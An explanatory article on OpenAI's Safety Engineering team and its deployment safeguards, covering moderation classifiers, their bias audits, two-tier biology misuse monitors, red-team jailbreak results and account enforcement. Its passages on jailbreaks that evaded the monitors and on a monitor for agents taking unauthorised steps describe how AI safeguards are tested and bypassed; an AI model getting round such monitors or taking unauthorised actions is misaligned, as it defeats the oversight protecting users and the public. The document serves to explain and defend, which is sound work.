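# OpenAI's Safety Engineering team and its deployment safeguards

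## What the Safety Engineering team does and where it sits

Safety Engineering is a team of software engineers at OpenAI. It belongs to Safety Systems, the OpenAI organisation responsible for making models safe to deploy, and it works mostly on the software around the models. That software has to serve both ChatGPT and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products.

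The Safety Engineering team exists because training alone doesn't prevent all misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and it will refuse most of them, but some wordings can still get through. A user may also try many small variations of the same request across conversations, and a model that processes one conversation at a time can't detect the pattern or close the account. A released product therefore also needs systems outside the model that check traffic against the usage policies (OpenAI's published rules on what people may not do with its products), act when someone breaks those rules, and recover when a server fails. Much of the team's work is ordinary engineering like that last task.

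### Why checking traffic is hard

The basic tool is the content classifier, a model that scores how likely text, images or audio are to fall in a prohibited category. Engineers choose a threshold, say 0.8, and the system flags everything that scores above it. Recall and precision measure how well the flagging works. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

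An invented example shows how far apart recall and precision can be. Suppose 1,000,000 messages arrive in a day and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier has 90% recall, so it catches 90 of the harmful messages and misses 10. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Of the 10,089 messages it flags, 90 are harmful, which gives a precision of about 0.9%.

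In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When harm is this rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first (about 111 times as large here), so better recall barely improves precision. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful messages would still have a precision of only about 1%.

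Suppose raising the threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 60%. Wrong flags fall to about 100 and precision rises to 37.5%, but 40 harmful messages get through instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If the sender's account is closed, the looser setting's 9,999 mistakes a day would be a disaster. If a person reads each flagged message for one minute, the looser setting requires 168 hours of reading for every day of traffic. If another model runs a second, more careful check, the mistakes use some extra computing but do little other harm.

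That second check introduces latency, the delay a safeguard adds before the user sees an answer. A large model that reasons about a written policy may judge hard cases better than a small classifier, but it takes longer, and few users would tolerate the wait on every message. One solution is to run the fast classifier on every message and the slow model only on the roughly 1% that the classifier flags. OpenAI's misuse monitor, which checks conversations for prohibited biological, chemical or cyber help, uses this two-tier design.

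### What the job postings cover

Most public information about Safety Engineering comes from job postings, nearly all undated. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*, which was online in August 2026, describes a team that "builds the platforms and tools that make OpenAI's models safe to use". The engineer would make internal tools, with a focus on "mental health and other vulnerable-user protections". OpenAI's *Fullstack Engineer, Safety Engineering* lists the same duties ("full-stack" engineers build both the screens and the databases behind them).

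These tools are for colleagues inside OpenAI. For example, a policy writer working out how ChatGPT should answer someone who hints at self-harm needs many example conversations, a way to label each one as handled well or badly, and a view of the cases where the model keeps going wrong. After the policy or the training data changes, the writer looks again. OpenAI wants the engineer to tighten that loop between policy, data and training, and to cut what it calls the "time-to-fix" for safety issues. It asks for JavaScript, React and Python but doesn't require direct experience with AI. The engineer is also expected to turn successful internal workflows into products for outside developers. OpenAI already has at least one similar safety product, the moderation endpoint, which is an API service that returns category scores for content a developer submits. The postings don't link it to this team.

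A second kind of work is closer to live traffic. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety* describes a role building and maintaining "anti-abuse and content moderation infrastructure" and diagnosing and fixing incidents as they happen. The tools are standard for a large web service. Kubernetes runs programs across many servers, Kafka carries streams of events between them, Postgres stores records, Terraform sets up the machines, and all of it runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI does not publish how it connects these tools. A common arrangement would put each message into a Kafka stream, have programs on Kubernetes score it, and write the result to a database that an enforcement system can read. OpenAI also wants someone who knows "when to build a quick, good-enough fix" and when to invest in something lasting, because the product they protect from abuse changes every few weeks.

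In this posting, which was still online in November 2026, OpenAI places the role in Safety Systems and never mentions Safety Engineering. The most likely link to the team is the phrase "help us build out our trust and safety capabilities", which OpenAI also used for its *Research Engineer, Safety Engineering* role. Both jobs probably belonged to one group when OpenAI wrote the postings, but this isn't certain.

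The research engineer role, now closed, covered the widest stretch of a model's life, from filtering text before training, through evaluation after training and safeguards at release, to continuous monitoring of models in use. OpenAI asked for people who knew distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Distillation is useful for making a classifier small enough to run on every message, so the team's remit has at some point included training models as well as building tools around them.

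OpenAI's posting for a *Technical Program Manager, Safety Systems Engineering* describes a coordinating role, a "Safety Engineering TPM" who would oversee the integration of safety research and mitigations into ChatGPT and the API. A copy on an investment firm's job board was labeled "Posted 6+ months ago" in May 2026, so the role dates from November 2025 or earlier. Much of the job concerns resources. The manager draws up a compute roadmap, because every check on every message takes processor time. The manager also handles data residency, the requirement that some customers' data stay in a particular country or region. A safeguard that sends messages elsewhere for scoring could breach that requirement, so it may have to run locally too. The manager's other duties include incident management, regular updates to the mitigations, and a queue of infrastructure requests from other teams.

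All of this is evidence of what OpenAI meant people to do, but the people it hires may end up doing something else. Readers also can't infer the team's work from the finished systems, because OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes with each model on risks, tests and safeguards, seldom name the team that built a given safeguard. In November 2026 the company's research index, *Research and releases*, had 56 entries, on subjects from automated red teaming to monitors that use a model's internal activity, under a heading that credits them to "the OpenAI team". The misuse monitor and the 2026 misalignment monitor, which checks an agent's reasoning and actions for steps the user did not authorise, both fit the postings well. It is still safest to describe them as OpenAI's, because that fit doesn't establish which team built them.

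### The teams around it

Safety Engineering's closest colleagues are the researchers in Safety Systems. OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight* role covers new machine-learning research on robustness and oversight, and new methods for finding misuse and misalignment. Roughly, the researchers find out whether a method works, and the engineers make it work at scale. The division can't be very sharp, because the research engineer role, now closed, required both research and engineering.

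Model policy writers decide how a model should behave, and the full-stack engineers build labelling and review tools for them. Preparedness, another group, deals with the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* places Preparedness within Safety Systems and gives it the job of predicting what frontier models will be able to do and keeping safeguards on track to match those capabilities. Several postings list Integrity as a partner of the safety teams, one of them alongside User Operations, but they don't explain what Integrity does.

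The API Safety team is the easiest to confuse with Safety Engineering, but it sits in a different part of the company, Core Product & Platform. OpenAI's job posting *Software Engineer, API Safety*, online in November 2026, makes the team's engineers responsible for the "availability, latency, and scalability of safeguards" on API traffic. For example, they would have to fix a safety check that added half a second to every answer in a customer's app, or one that went down and took the app with it. The team also builds dashboards and controls that let developers see safety events and tell OpenAI how they are using a model.

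API Safety's work overlaps somewhat with that of the Safety Engineering programme manager, who is also supposed to get mitigations into the API. A plausible reading is that Safety Engineering builds what the programme manager posting calls "common safety infrastructure", shared by all products, while API Safety builds and runs the part that developers use. This arrangement makes sense because a team that has to answer for a slow product has a reason to make its safeguards fast. The team also has a reason to want fewer safeguards, which is presumably why the research on what to check for is done elsewhere.

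### Launch reviews and risk tables

These teams work together on launches. OpenAI puts new models and products through a safety review, and its *Program Manager, Safety* job posting is for the person who coordinates this review. The work starts at "early scoping" and continues through a post-launch review. The manager tracks risk tables, mitigations, monitoring plans and decision points.

OpenAI's posting does not define a risk table. In other industries, the equivalent is a list of things that could go wrong, with the severity, planned remedy and person responsible for each. In a hypothetical row for a voice feature, the risk might be that users will make the model imitate a real person, and the mitigation might be a classifier on the model's audio output. The monitoring plan would set out how staff will find out, after release, that the classifier is missing cases. At the decision point,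 someone with authority would review the remaining risk and either accept it or hold the launch.

OpenAI does not specify in the posting who that someone is. In April 2025 a spokesperson said that the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", an internal committee whose leadership rotates yearly, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

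After the launch, the programme manager is supposed to turn what went wrong into "concrete improvements to automated safeguards, tooling, and review processes". If staff keep catching the same failure by hand, that gives engineers a reason to build a new tool or classifier.

Whether the process gets enough time is in dispute. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With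 Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), so he was close to the launches, but he reported on the safeguards rather than building them. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave some support to his point about pace in a July 2026 memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. Chen told staff that the demands on safety were increasing and that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence".

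### Where Safety Systems came from

Safety Systems dates from 2023. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 that March, it had a trust and safety division led by Dave Willner, who stepped down in July. By December, The Information reported, OpenAI had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three groups. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), techyes' mirror of an item from The Verge, summarises that report. Safety Systems became responsible for deploying models safely, Superalignment for aligning AI that surpasses humans, and Preparedness for safety assessments. The engineering postings still use the phrase "trust and safety", which suggests that some of the old division's work went to Safety Systems.

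Lilian Weng led the organisation until 2024, when Johannes Heidecke took over. (Weng went on to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. In the summer of 2026 The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI, though to work on AI that improves AI, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) recounts.)

The best public estimate is that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, the OpenAI board member who chairs its safety and security committee, gave that figure in May 2026 when he testified in the case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to The Verge's coverage, mirrored in techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. The total includes Safety Systems, which he said works on guardrails and evaluations, as well as Preparedness, alignment, model policy, and other teams that focus on investigations. Safety Engineering is only part of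 one of these groups. Kolter counted Preparedness separately from Safety Systems, but OpenAI's own posting places it within Safety Systems, so the organizational structure is evidently not fixed.

Two months later, in July 2026, Heidecke left and OpenAI moved its safety teams again, this time under Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) notes that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams at the company, left the same month. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), a company spokesperson said that the research leads for cybersecurity,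 for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The two accounts agree on who does the work but disagree on whether Preparedness is still a team.

For engineers who build safeguards, the reporting line matters more than the team's name. Chen argued for the July merger by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That is a real advantage for software safeguards, because a classifier takes time to build and a team that first hears of a product at the final review has no time left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* sets out critics' worry that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less leverage to delay or stop a product.

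## 2023 and 2024: moderation classifiers after the GPT-4 launch

OpenAI already had a working content classifier when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. OpenAI opened the classifier to developers through the moderation endpoint in August 2022, so it is older than Safety Systems. At first the endpoint took only text. It was free for content from OpenAI's own API and did not support other traffic, according to the launch post, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

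### Categories and model

The classifier's scheme has five top-level categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three are divided into levels. Sexual content, for example, ranges from medical or educational text, which is allowed, through erotic text and depictions of illegal acts to anything involving minors. The allowed levels help keep labelling consistent. The one for hate covers neutral statements about a group and hateful remarks that someone quotes in order to comment on them, which labellers would otherwise classify differently. The classifier predicts eight categories: the five top-level ones, plus the most severe level each of sexual content, hate and violence.

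The model began as a lightweight GPT model already trained on a large body of text. The researchers replaced its final layer with eight small networks, or heads, one per category. Each head gives its own score, so a message can score high for both hate and violence. The researchers found that separate heads caused less interference between categories than a single shared network with eight outputs, and needed fewer parameters.

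### Searching for rare examples

Finding training examples was harder. In a sample of user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%, so a labeller would have to read nearly 6,000 prompts, on average, to find one threat. Public datasets contain far more hateful text, but models trained on them did badly on OpenAI's traffic. Much of the public data is short posts from sites like Twitter, while OpenAI's traffic consisted of much longer texts.

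The researchers used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The latest classifier first scores a large random sample of production traffic, with personal details masked. Three selection rules then run in parallel. One picks items at random, so that part of the training set still resembles real traffic. Another picks items that score above a threshold, which are likely to be harmful. The third picks items that score close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. The researchers pool these items and reweight them for variety, so that a kind of sample 100 times as common as another gets only about 10 times the weight. Labellers judge the pooled items, the researchers retrain the classifier, and the new version scores the next sample.

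The researchers tested this active learning loop against random sampling. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 production samples, and the researchers sent about 2,000 of them to labellers. About 40% of the samples selected through active learning were harmful in at least one category, against 3.4% of the random ones. The increase in harmful samples ranged from 10 times for sexual content involving minors to 22 times for hateful threats. The classifier also improved more in every category when trained on the active learning samples.

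Even so, 22 times a tiny number is still small. The share of hateful threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, which works out at about 13 examples in a batch of 2,000 instead of fewer than one. For the rarest categories the researchers therefore had a language model write extra examples, which they checked by hand. (A later method, LASER, goes after the same problem.)

The rarity of harmful content also makes it hard to check the labellers. If 99% of items are harmless, a labeller who marks everything as harmless will agree with an auditor 99% of the time. For each category, the auditors therefore measured agreement on 10 items that labellers had marked as harmful and 10 that the model had scored above 50%.

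Labelled production traffic improved the classifier more than anything else the researchers added. They measured accuracy with AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of harmful items in the test. Trained on about 90,000 public examples, the classifier scored 0.417 for hate on production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the same additions raised the score from 0.063 to 0.086 and then to 0.621.

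Many of the synthetic examples were meant to reduce bias. An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either an identity group or an object, such as a black blanket, so that the classifier would learn that neither the insult nor the word "black" is hateful by itself. This helped, but Markov and colleagues reported that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score. The classifier also handled misspelled text poorly. Only about 5% of its training samples were in languages other than English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested it on those languages.

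### What surrounded GPT-4 at launch

With GPT-4, classifiers became one part of a larger set of safeguards. OpenAI distinguished changes to the model from mitigations around it in the system card for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The changes to the model included training it to refuse certain requests and using data from earlier models to make it more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past those refusals.

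Outside the model, OpenAI relied on usage policies, some precautions in the user interface, and monitoring for violations. It monitored with human reviewers, trained classifiers, and fixed rules, and acted against users who repeatedly sent prompts that broke the policies. For the GPT-4 launch, it also trained classifiers to detect types of risk it had not monitored before.

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that the effectiveness of these mitigations "varies", but that together they had made harmful content significantly harder to produce than with an early version of GPT-4, though some risk remained. It gave no recall or precision figures with this assessment, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from training the model and how much from the classifiers. In 2025, OpenAI supplemented the classifiers with monitors that reason about a conversation.

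### Moderating from a written policy

A trained classifier learns its policy from labelled examples. If OpenAI changes its definition of harassment, people have to relabel the data and train the classifier again. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) describes how to avoid most of this work by giving GPT‑4 the policy itself.

Policy experts write a policy and label a small set of examples, the "golden set". GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the two disagree, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguity in the wording, and revise the policy. They repeat the test until they are satisfied.

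Suppose a policy bans advice on self-harm. An expert marks a question about cleaning a self-inflicted wound as allowed, but GPT-4 marks it as a violation because it concerns self-harm. The policy doesn't address first aid, so the expert adds a sentence allowing it and runs the test again.

OpenAI claimed that this cut the cycle of policy changes "from months to hours", but that doesn't establish how well GPT-4 moderates. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reported that OpenAI found the technique did worse than experienced human moderators but better than lightly trained people. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 could carry biases from its training into its judgements, and that people needed to keep checking the results. The small golden set is another weakness. Even if experts revise a policy until GPT-4 agrees with them on every example, GPT-4 may still fail on cases the set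 leaves out.

For large volumes, OpenAI suggested distillation, which meant using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model. That would bring back the need to retrain after each policy change, but GPT-4 could do most of the relabelling. By May 2024 the company was using GPT-4 as a tool for both writing content policy and making moderation decisions, according to its safety update for the AI Seoul Summit (OpenAI, 2024). The safety reasoner of 2025 also works from a written policy.

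### The 2024 model

In September 2024 OpenAI replaced the classifier behind its Moderation API with one built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new classifier could score images as well as text in six categories covering violence, self-harm and sexual content. The classifier also had two new text-only categories for advice on wrongdoing, one of them for violent wrongdoing.

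The largest improvement was in languages other than English, a weakness Markov and colleagues had acknowledged. In an internal test of 40 languages, the new model scored 42% better overall and improved in 98% of them, so presumably one language got worse. Scores rose 6.4-fold in Telugu, 5.6-fold in Bengali and 4.6-fold in Marathi. The measure was again AUPRC, which can't exceed 1, so the old model scored at most about 0.16 in Telugu and must have been close to useless for many Telugu speakers' apps. OpenAI reported that the new model did better in ten languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, than the old model had in English.

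Results by category were less even. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) gives text scores from the time of the 2024 release. The test data came from the same public collection that Markov and colleagues had used, so the scores can be roughly compared with those of the 2022 classifier, though some category definitions may have changed.

| Category | AUPRC, 2022 classifier | AUPRC, 2024 model |
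|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hate, threatening | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Violence, graphic | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |

The two categories that scored lowest in 2022, graphic violence and harassment, improved the most, while hate did not improve. Among the categories OpenAI has added since, threatening harassment (0.637) and instructions for self-harm (0.673) score lowest.

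### The endpoint in late 2026

The 2024 model was still the one OpenAI offered in June 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI's developer guide listed 13 categories and described the endpoint as free for text and for images of up to 20 MB. The endpoint does not handle audio. Developers can now also get moderation scores in the same request that generates an answer, with separate scores for the user's input and the model's output.

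These scores don't block anything by themselves. The model generates its answer as usual, and the developer has to program how the app responds to the scores. OpenAI advises developers to treat them as signals rather than automatic blocks, partly because a refusal that discusses harmful content can itself trigger a flag. If an app streams its answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole answer is ready, when the user may already have read it.

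Seven of the 13 categories, including sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If a developer submits only an image, the endpoint returns 0 for those categories even though the model did not check them, so the score can be misleading.

OpenAI released a separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in November 2026. Organisations must apply for access and have a way to review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). OpenAI estimated that on user uploads the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The share of flagged images that are abusive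 would therefore roughly double.

### What an outside audit found

Most of these figures are OpenAI's own. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) independently tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services were from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw (a Google company that makes the Perspective API). The study used four English datasets, each with equal amounts of hateful and harmless text, and compared results for eight groups. OpenAI's and Amazon's services performed best overall, but OpenAI's error rates varied widely.

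| Dataset | Type of text | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long, explicit | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| HateXplain | Short, explicit | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Implicit, written by people | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit, partly machine-written | 5.6% | 33.2% |

The last figure looks wrong. Hartmann and colleagues also report that OpenAI's classifier was 70.3% accurate on ToxiGen. Because the dataset is balanced and the classifier wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless text, that accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%. The same calculation works for the other four services. If 54% is right, OpenAI's classifier missed about half of the hateful text in both datasets of implicit hate speech.

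Implicit hate conveys contempt through stereotype, irony or insinuation, without slurs. The researchers traced many of the errors to the services' reliance on words that name a group. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" made OpenAI's service more likely to label harmless text as hate, and pleasant words like "lucky" and "health" made it more likely to label hateful text as harmless.

Taken together, the five services were most likely to flag harmless speech when it was about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, and implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's service was worst at separating hateful from harmless text about LGBTQIA+ people on the Civil Comments dataset, but best at it for that group on HateXplain. When the researchers changed only the group named in a sentence and measured how far the score moved,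 OpenAI's service seemed the least biased of the five.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of the errors. Of OpenAI's false positives, 15% were neutral sentences that named a group, 12% were descriptive statements, 10% contained reclaimed slurs, and 6% were counter-speech, which responds to hate. The researchers thought another 10% were in fact hateful and were unsure about 13%, so some of the measured errors are disagreements over the dataset's labels.

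Some errors also came from the threshold for flagging a text. OpenAI's scores separated hateful from harmless ToxiGen texts much better than its yes-or-no flags did, so developers could have caught more hate by choosing a different threshold. Hartmann and colleagues criticised OpenAI and most other providers for giving developers little guidance on choosing one.

The audit ended in August 2024, a month before OpenAI replaced the model, so its rates don't describe the current endpoint. But hate scores have been flat since 2022, so there is little reason to assume that the problem has gone away. OpenAI acknowledges in its June 2026 document that the model may be biased, but the document's only figures are the gains from synthetic data in an earlier version, with no error rates by group.

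OpenAI published detection rates by racial group for its CSAM classifier. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out this gap and credit OpenAI for disclosing it. They note that nobody can say whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no comparable figures.

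## 2025: reasoning monitors and action against accounts

OpenAI built its moderation classifiers for content such as threats and sexual images, which can usually be recognized as harmful without further context. Biological misuse is harder to detect because a step towards a weapon can look like ordinary laboratory science. The same protocol might help one person develop a vaccine and another spread a disease. Both would ask about it in much the same words, so a classifier that has only learned which texts resemble each other has little basis for distinguishing their requests.

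The problem became pressing in 2025 because OpenAI's models were getting better at biology. OpenAI rates its models under the Preparedness Framework, which defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and the safeguards each level requires. A model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the April 2025 system card for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that neither had reached High, but several tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp". One test covered practical knowledge that is obscure outside the field. Both models scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but did not exceed the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

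### The misuse monitor from April to August

OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini with an early version of the misuse monitor, a reasoning model that could block a response. OpenAI tested the monitor by simulating whether it would have blocked 309 conversations that red-teamers (testers who try to get harmful answers) had flagged as unsafe after about 1,000 hours of work. The monitor missed four, a recall of 98.7%.

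All 309 conversations in the test were unsafe, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The test did not measure how many harmless conversations OpenAI's monitor would block. The simulation also left out people who change their approach after being blocked, for whom OpenAI relied on human monitoring.

In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold and called the decision precautionary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a taxonomy for sorting biological content, with three main categories:

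- Weaponisation covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use biology covers help that would let someone design, modify or spread a self-replicating agent, even if the purpose might be a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that wouldn't directly equip anyone for laboratory work.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponisation requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. This also limits the help legitimate researchers can get, so OpenAI planned trusted access for vetted researchers.

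The monitor now had two tiers. A topical classifier checked whether content concerned biology. If it did, the safety reasoner determined which category of the taxonomy it fell into, and so whether the user could see it. The system ran on user messages, calls to external tools, and the model's final output.

An invented example shows how two tiers save computing. Suppose the topical classifier uses 1 unit of computing per message, the safety reasoner uses 50, and the classifier passes 2% of messages to the reasoner. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units per message, compared with 50 if the safety reasoner ran on every message.

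The saving comes with some loss of recall. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of harmful messages, and the safety reasoner would catch 90% if it ran on all of them. If their misses are independent, the whole system catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Even if they aren't independent, the total must lie between 85% and 90% at these rates. Because the safety reasoner never receives messages the classifier drops, the classifier needs a threshold low enough that it drops very few harmful ones.

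OpenAI chose its threshold that way, requiring the topical classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. It reported these results for the two tiers:

| Tier | Task | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Separate biology from everything else | Resembles real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Safety reasoner | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | Hard cases labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

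About a quarter of what the topical classifier flagged had nothing to do with biology, but those errors only waste computing. The safety reasoner's false positives are more serious, because a user with a harmless question doesn't get an answer. OpenAI accepted them in exchange for higher recall. The July test consisted partly of jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and partly of borderline cases. It was much harder than the April test, so the drop from 98.7% to 83.8% doesn't mean that the monitor got worse. Neither figure is a catch rate for ordinary traffic.

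The monitor is also only a backup to the model's own training, meant to catch the unsafe answers the model still gives. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs, the trained model gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time without the monitor.

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent gave novices much help. People without a biology background took quizzes on producing two dangerous agents, using either ChatGPT agent or search engines and other ordinary resources. Average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, so it is decent evidence against a big advantage but can't rule out a small one.

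Outside testers had more success. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had access to the monitor's reasoning and policy text, which an ordinary attacker would not have. Over four rounds it found seven universal attacks, each a technique that works across many harmful requests. OpenAI patched all seven.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, repeats the July figures for the two tiers, because OpenAI reused the monitor models and did not retest them. The new evidence came from red-teaming. Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and examined ten examples from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged that the other two were grading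 errors. In a separate exercise, 19 biology PhDs spent about 380 hours attacking the model through the API. Three of their 46 reports contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three.

Still, the UK institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was patching it when it published the card.

### The safety reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard

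In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models built on the same approach as the safety reasoner, which anyone can download, examine and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes in a written policy and the content to be judged, reasons about how the policy applies to the content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could write its own policy on posts that discuss cheating.

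OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to moderate content from a written policy in 2023, but it trained the safety reasoner specifically for the job. It used reinforcement fine-tuning, giving the model policy-labelling tasks and rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. OpenAI can now change a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a model under strict policies, devotes a lot of computing to checking, and adjusts the policies as it learns the real risks. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing. The safety reasoner also checks images and videos from the Sora 2 video generator step by step. For self-harm and biology, a small, fast classifier screens content first.

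OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these models with others on three tests. Two of the tests use F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

| Model | Internal test, all policies right | 2022 moderation data, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal safety reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
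| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no safety fine-tuning) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

In the internal test, the model receives several policies at once and scores a point only if it classifies the text correctly under every one. A model that was right 88% of the time on each of five policies would score about 53% if its errors were independent. The special training helps most on this test. On ToxicChat, a public set of queries to a chatbot, the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than either open safeguard model.

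OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. The model can also be slow and need a lot of compute. Besides filtering traffic through a small classifier first, OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoner in parallel with the conversation, so that the user doesn't wait and OpenAI can step in if it finds something unsafe. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, so a reviewer can't treat the reasoning as a faithful record of how the model applied the policy.

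### Action against accounts

When the UK institute's jailbreak got past every layer, OpenAI argued that a real attacker would have triggered many flags while developing it and eventually lost the account. The argument depends on OpenAI's belief that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of persistent questioning. If so, one leaked answer does limited damage, as long as OpenAI detects the user.

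In ChatGPT, automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats look for such people, ban them, and try to catch any who return under another account. OpenAI may notify the police in extreme cases. Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through this process. Every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. OpenAI also revokes access for other reasons, such as when it detects that someone may be planning violence.

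The API is more difficult, because OpenAI sees the developer's account rather than the person typing. GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and offered through the API, and with it OpenAI introduced the safety identifier. This is a stable code that the developer attaches to each end user's requests, ideally a scrambled version of an email address or internal ID so that OpenAI receives no personal information. In its guide for developers, OpenAI describes enforcement at two levels, the individual user and the whole organisation:

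1. OpenAI sorts requests into risk thresholds.
2. If a particular user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can delay the streamed answer while it runs more checks. If the answer passes, streaming begins. If it fails, the user sees none of it.
3. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken the rules, it blocks that safety identifier, and all the user's later requests return an error.
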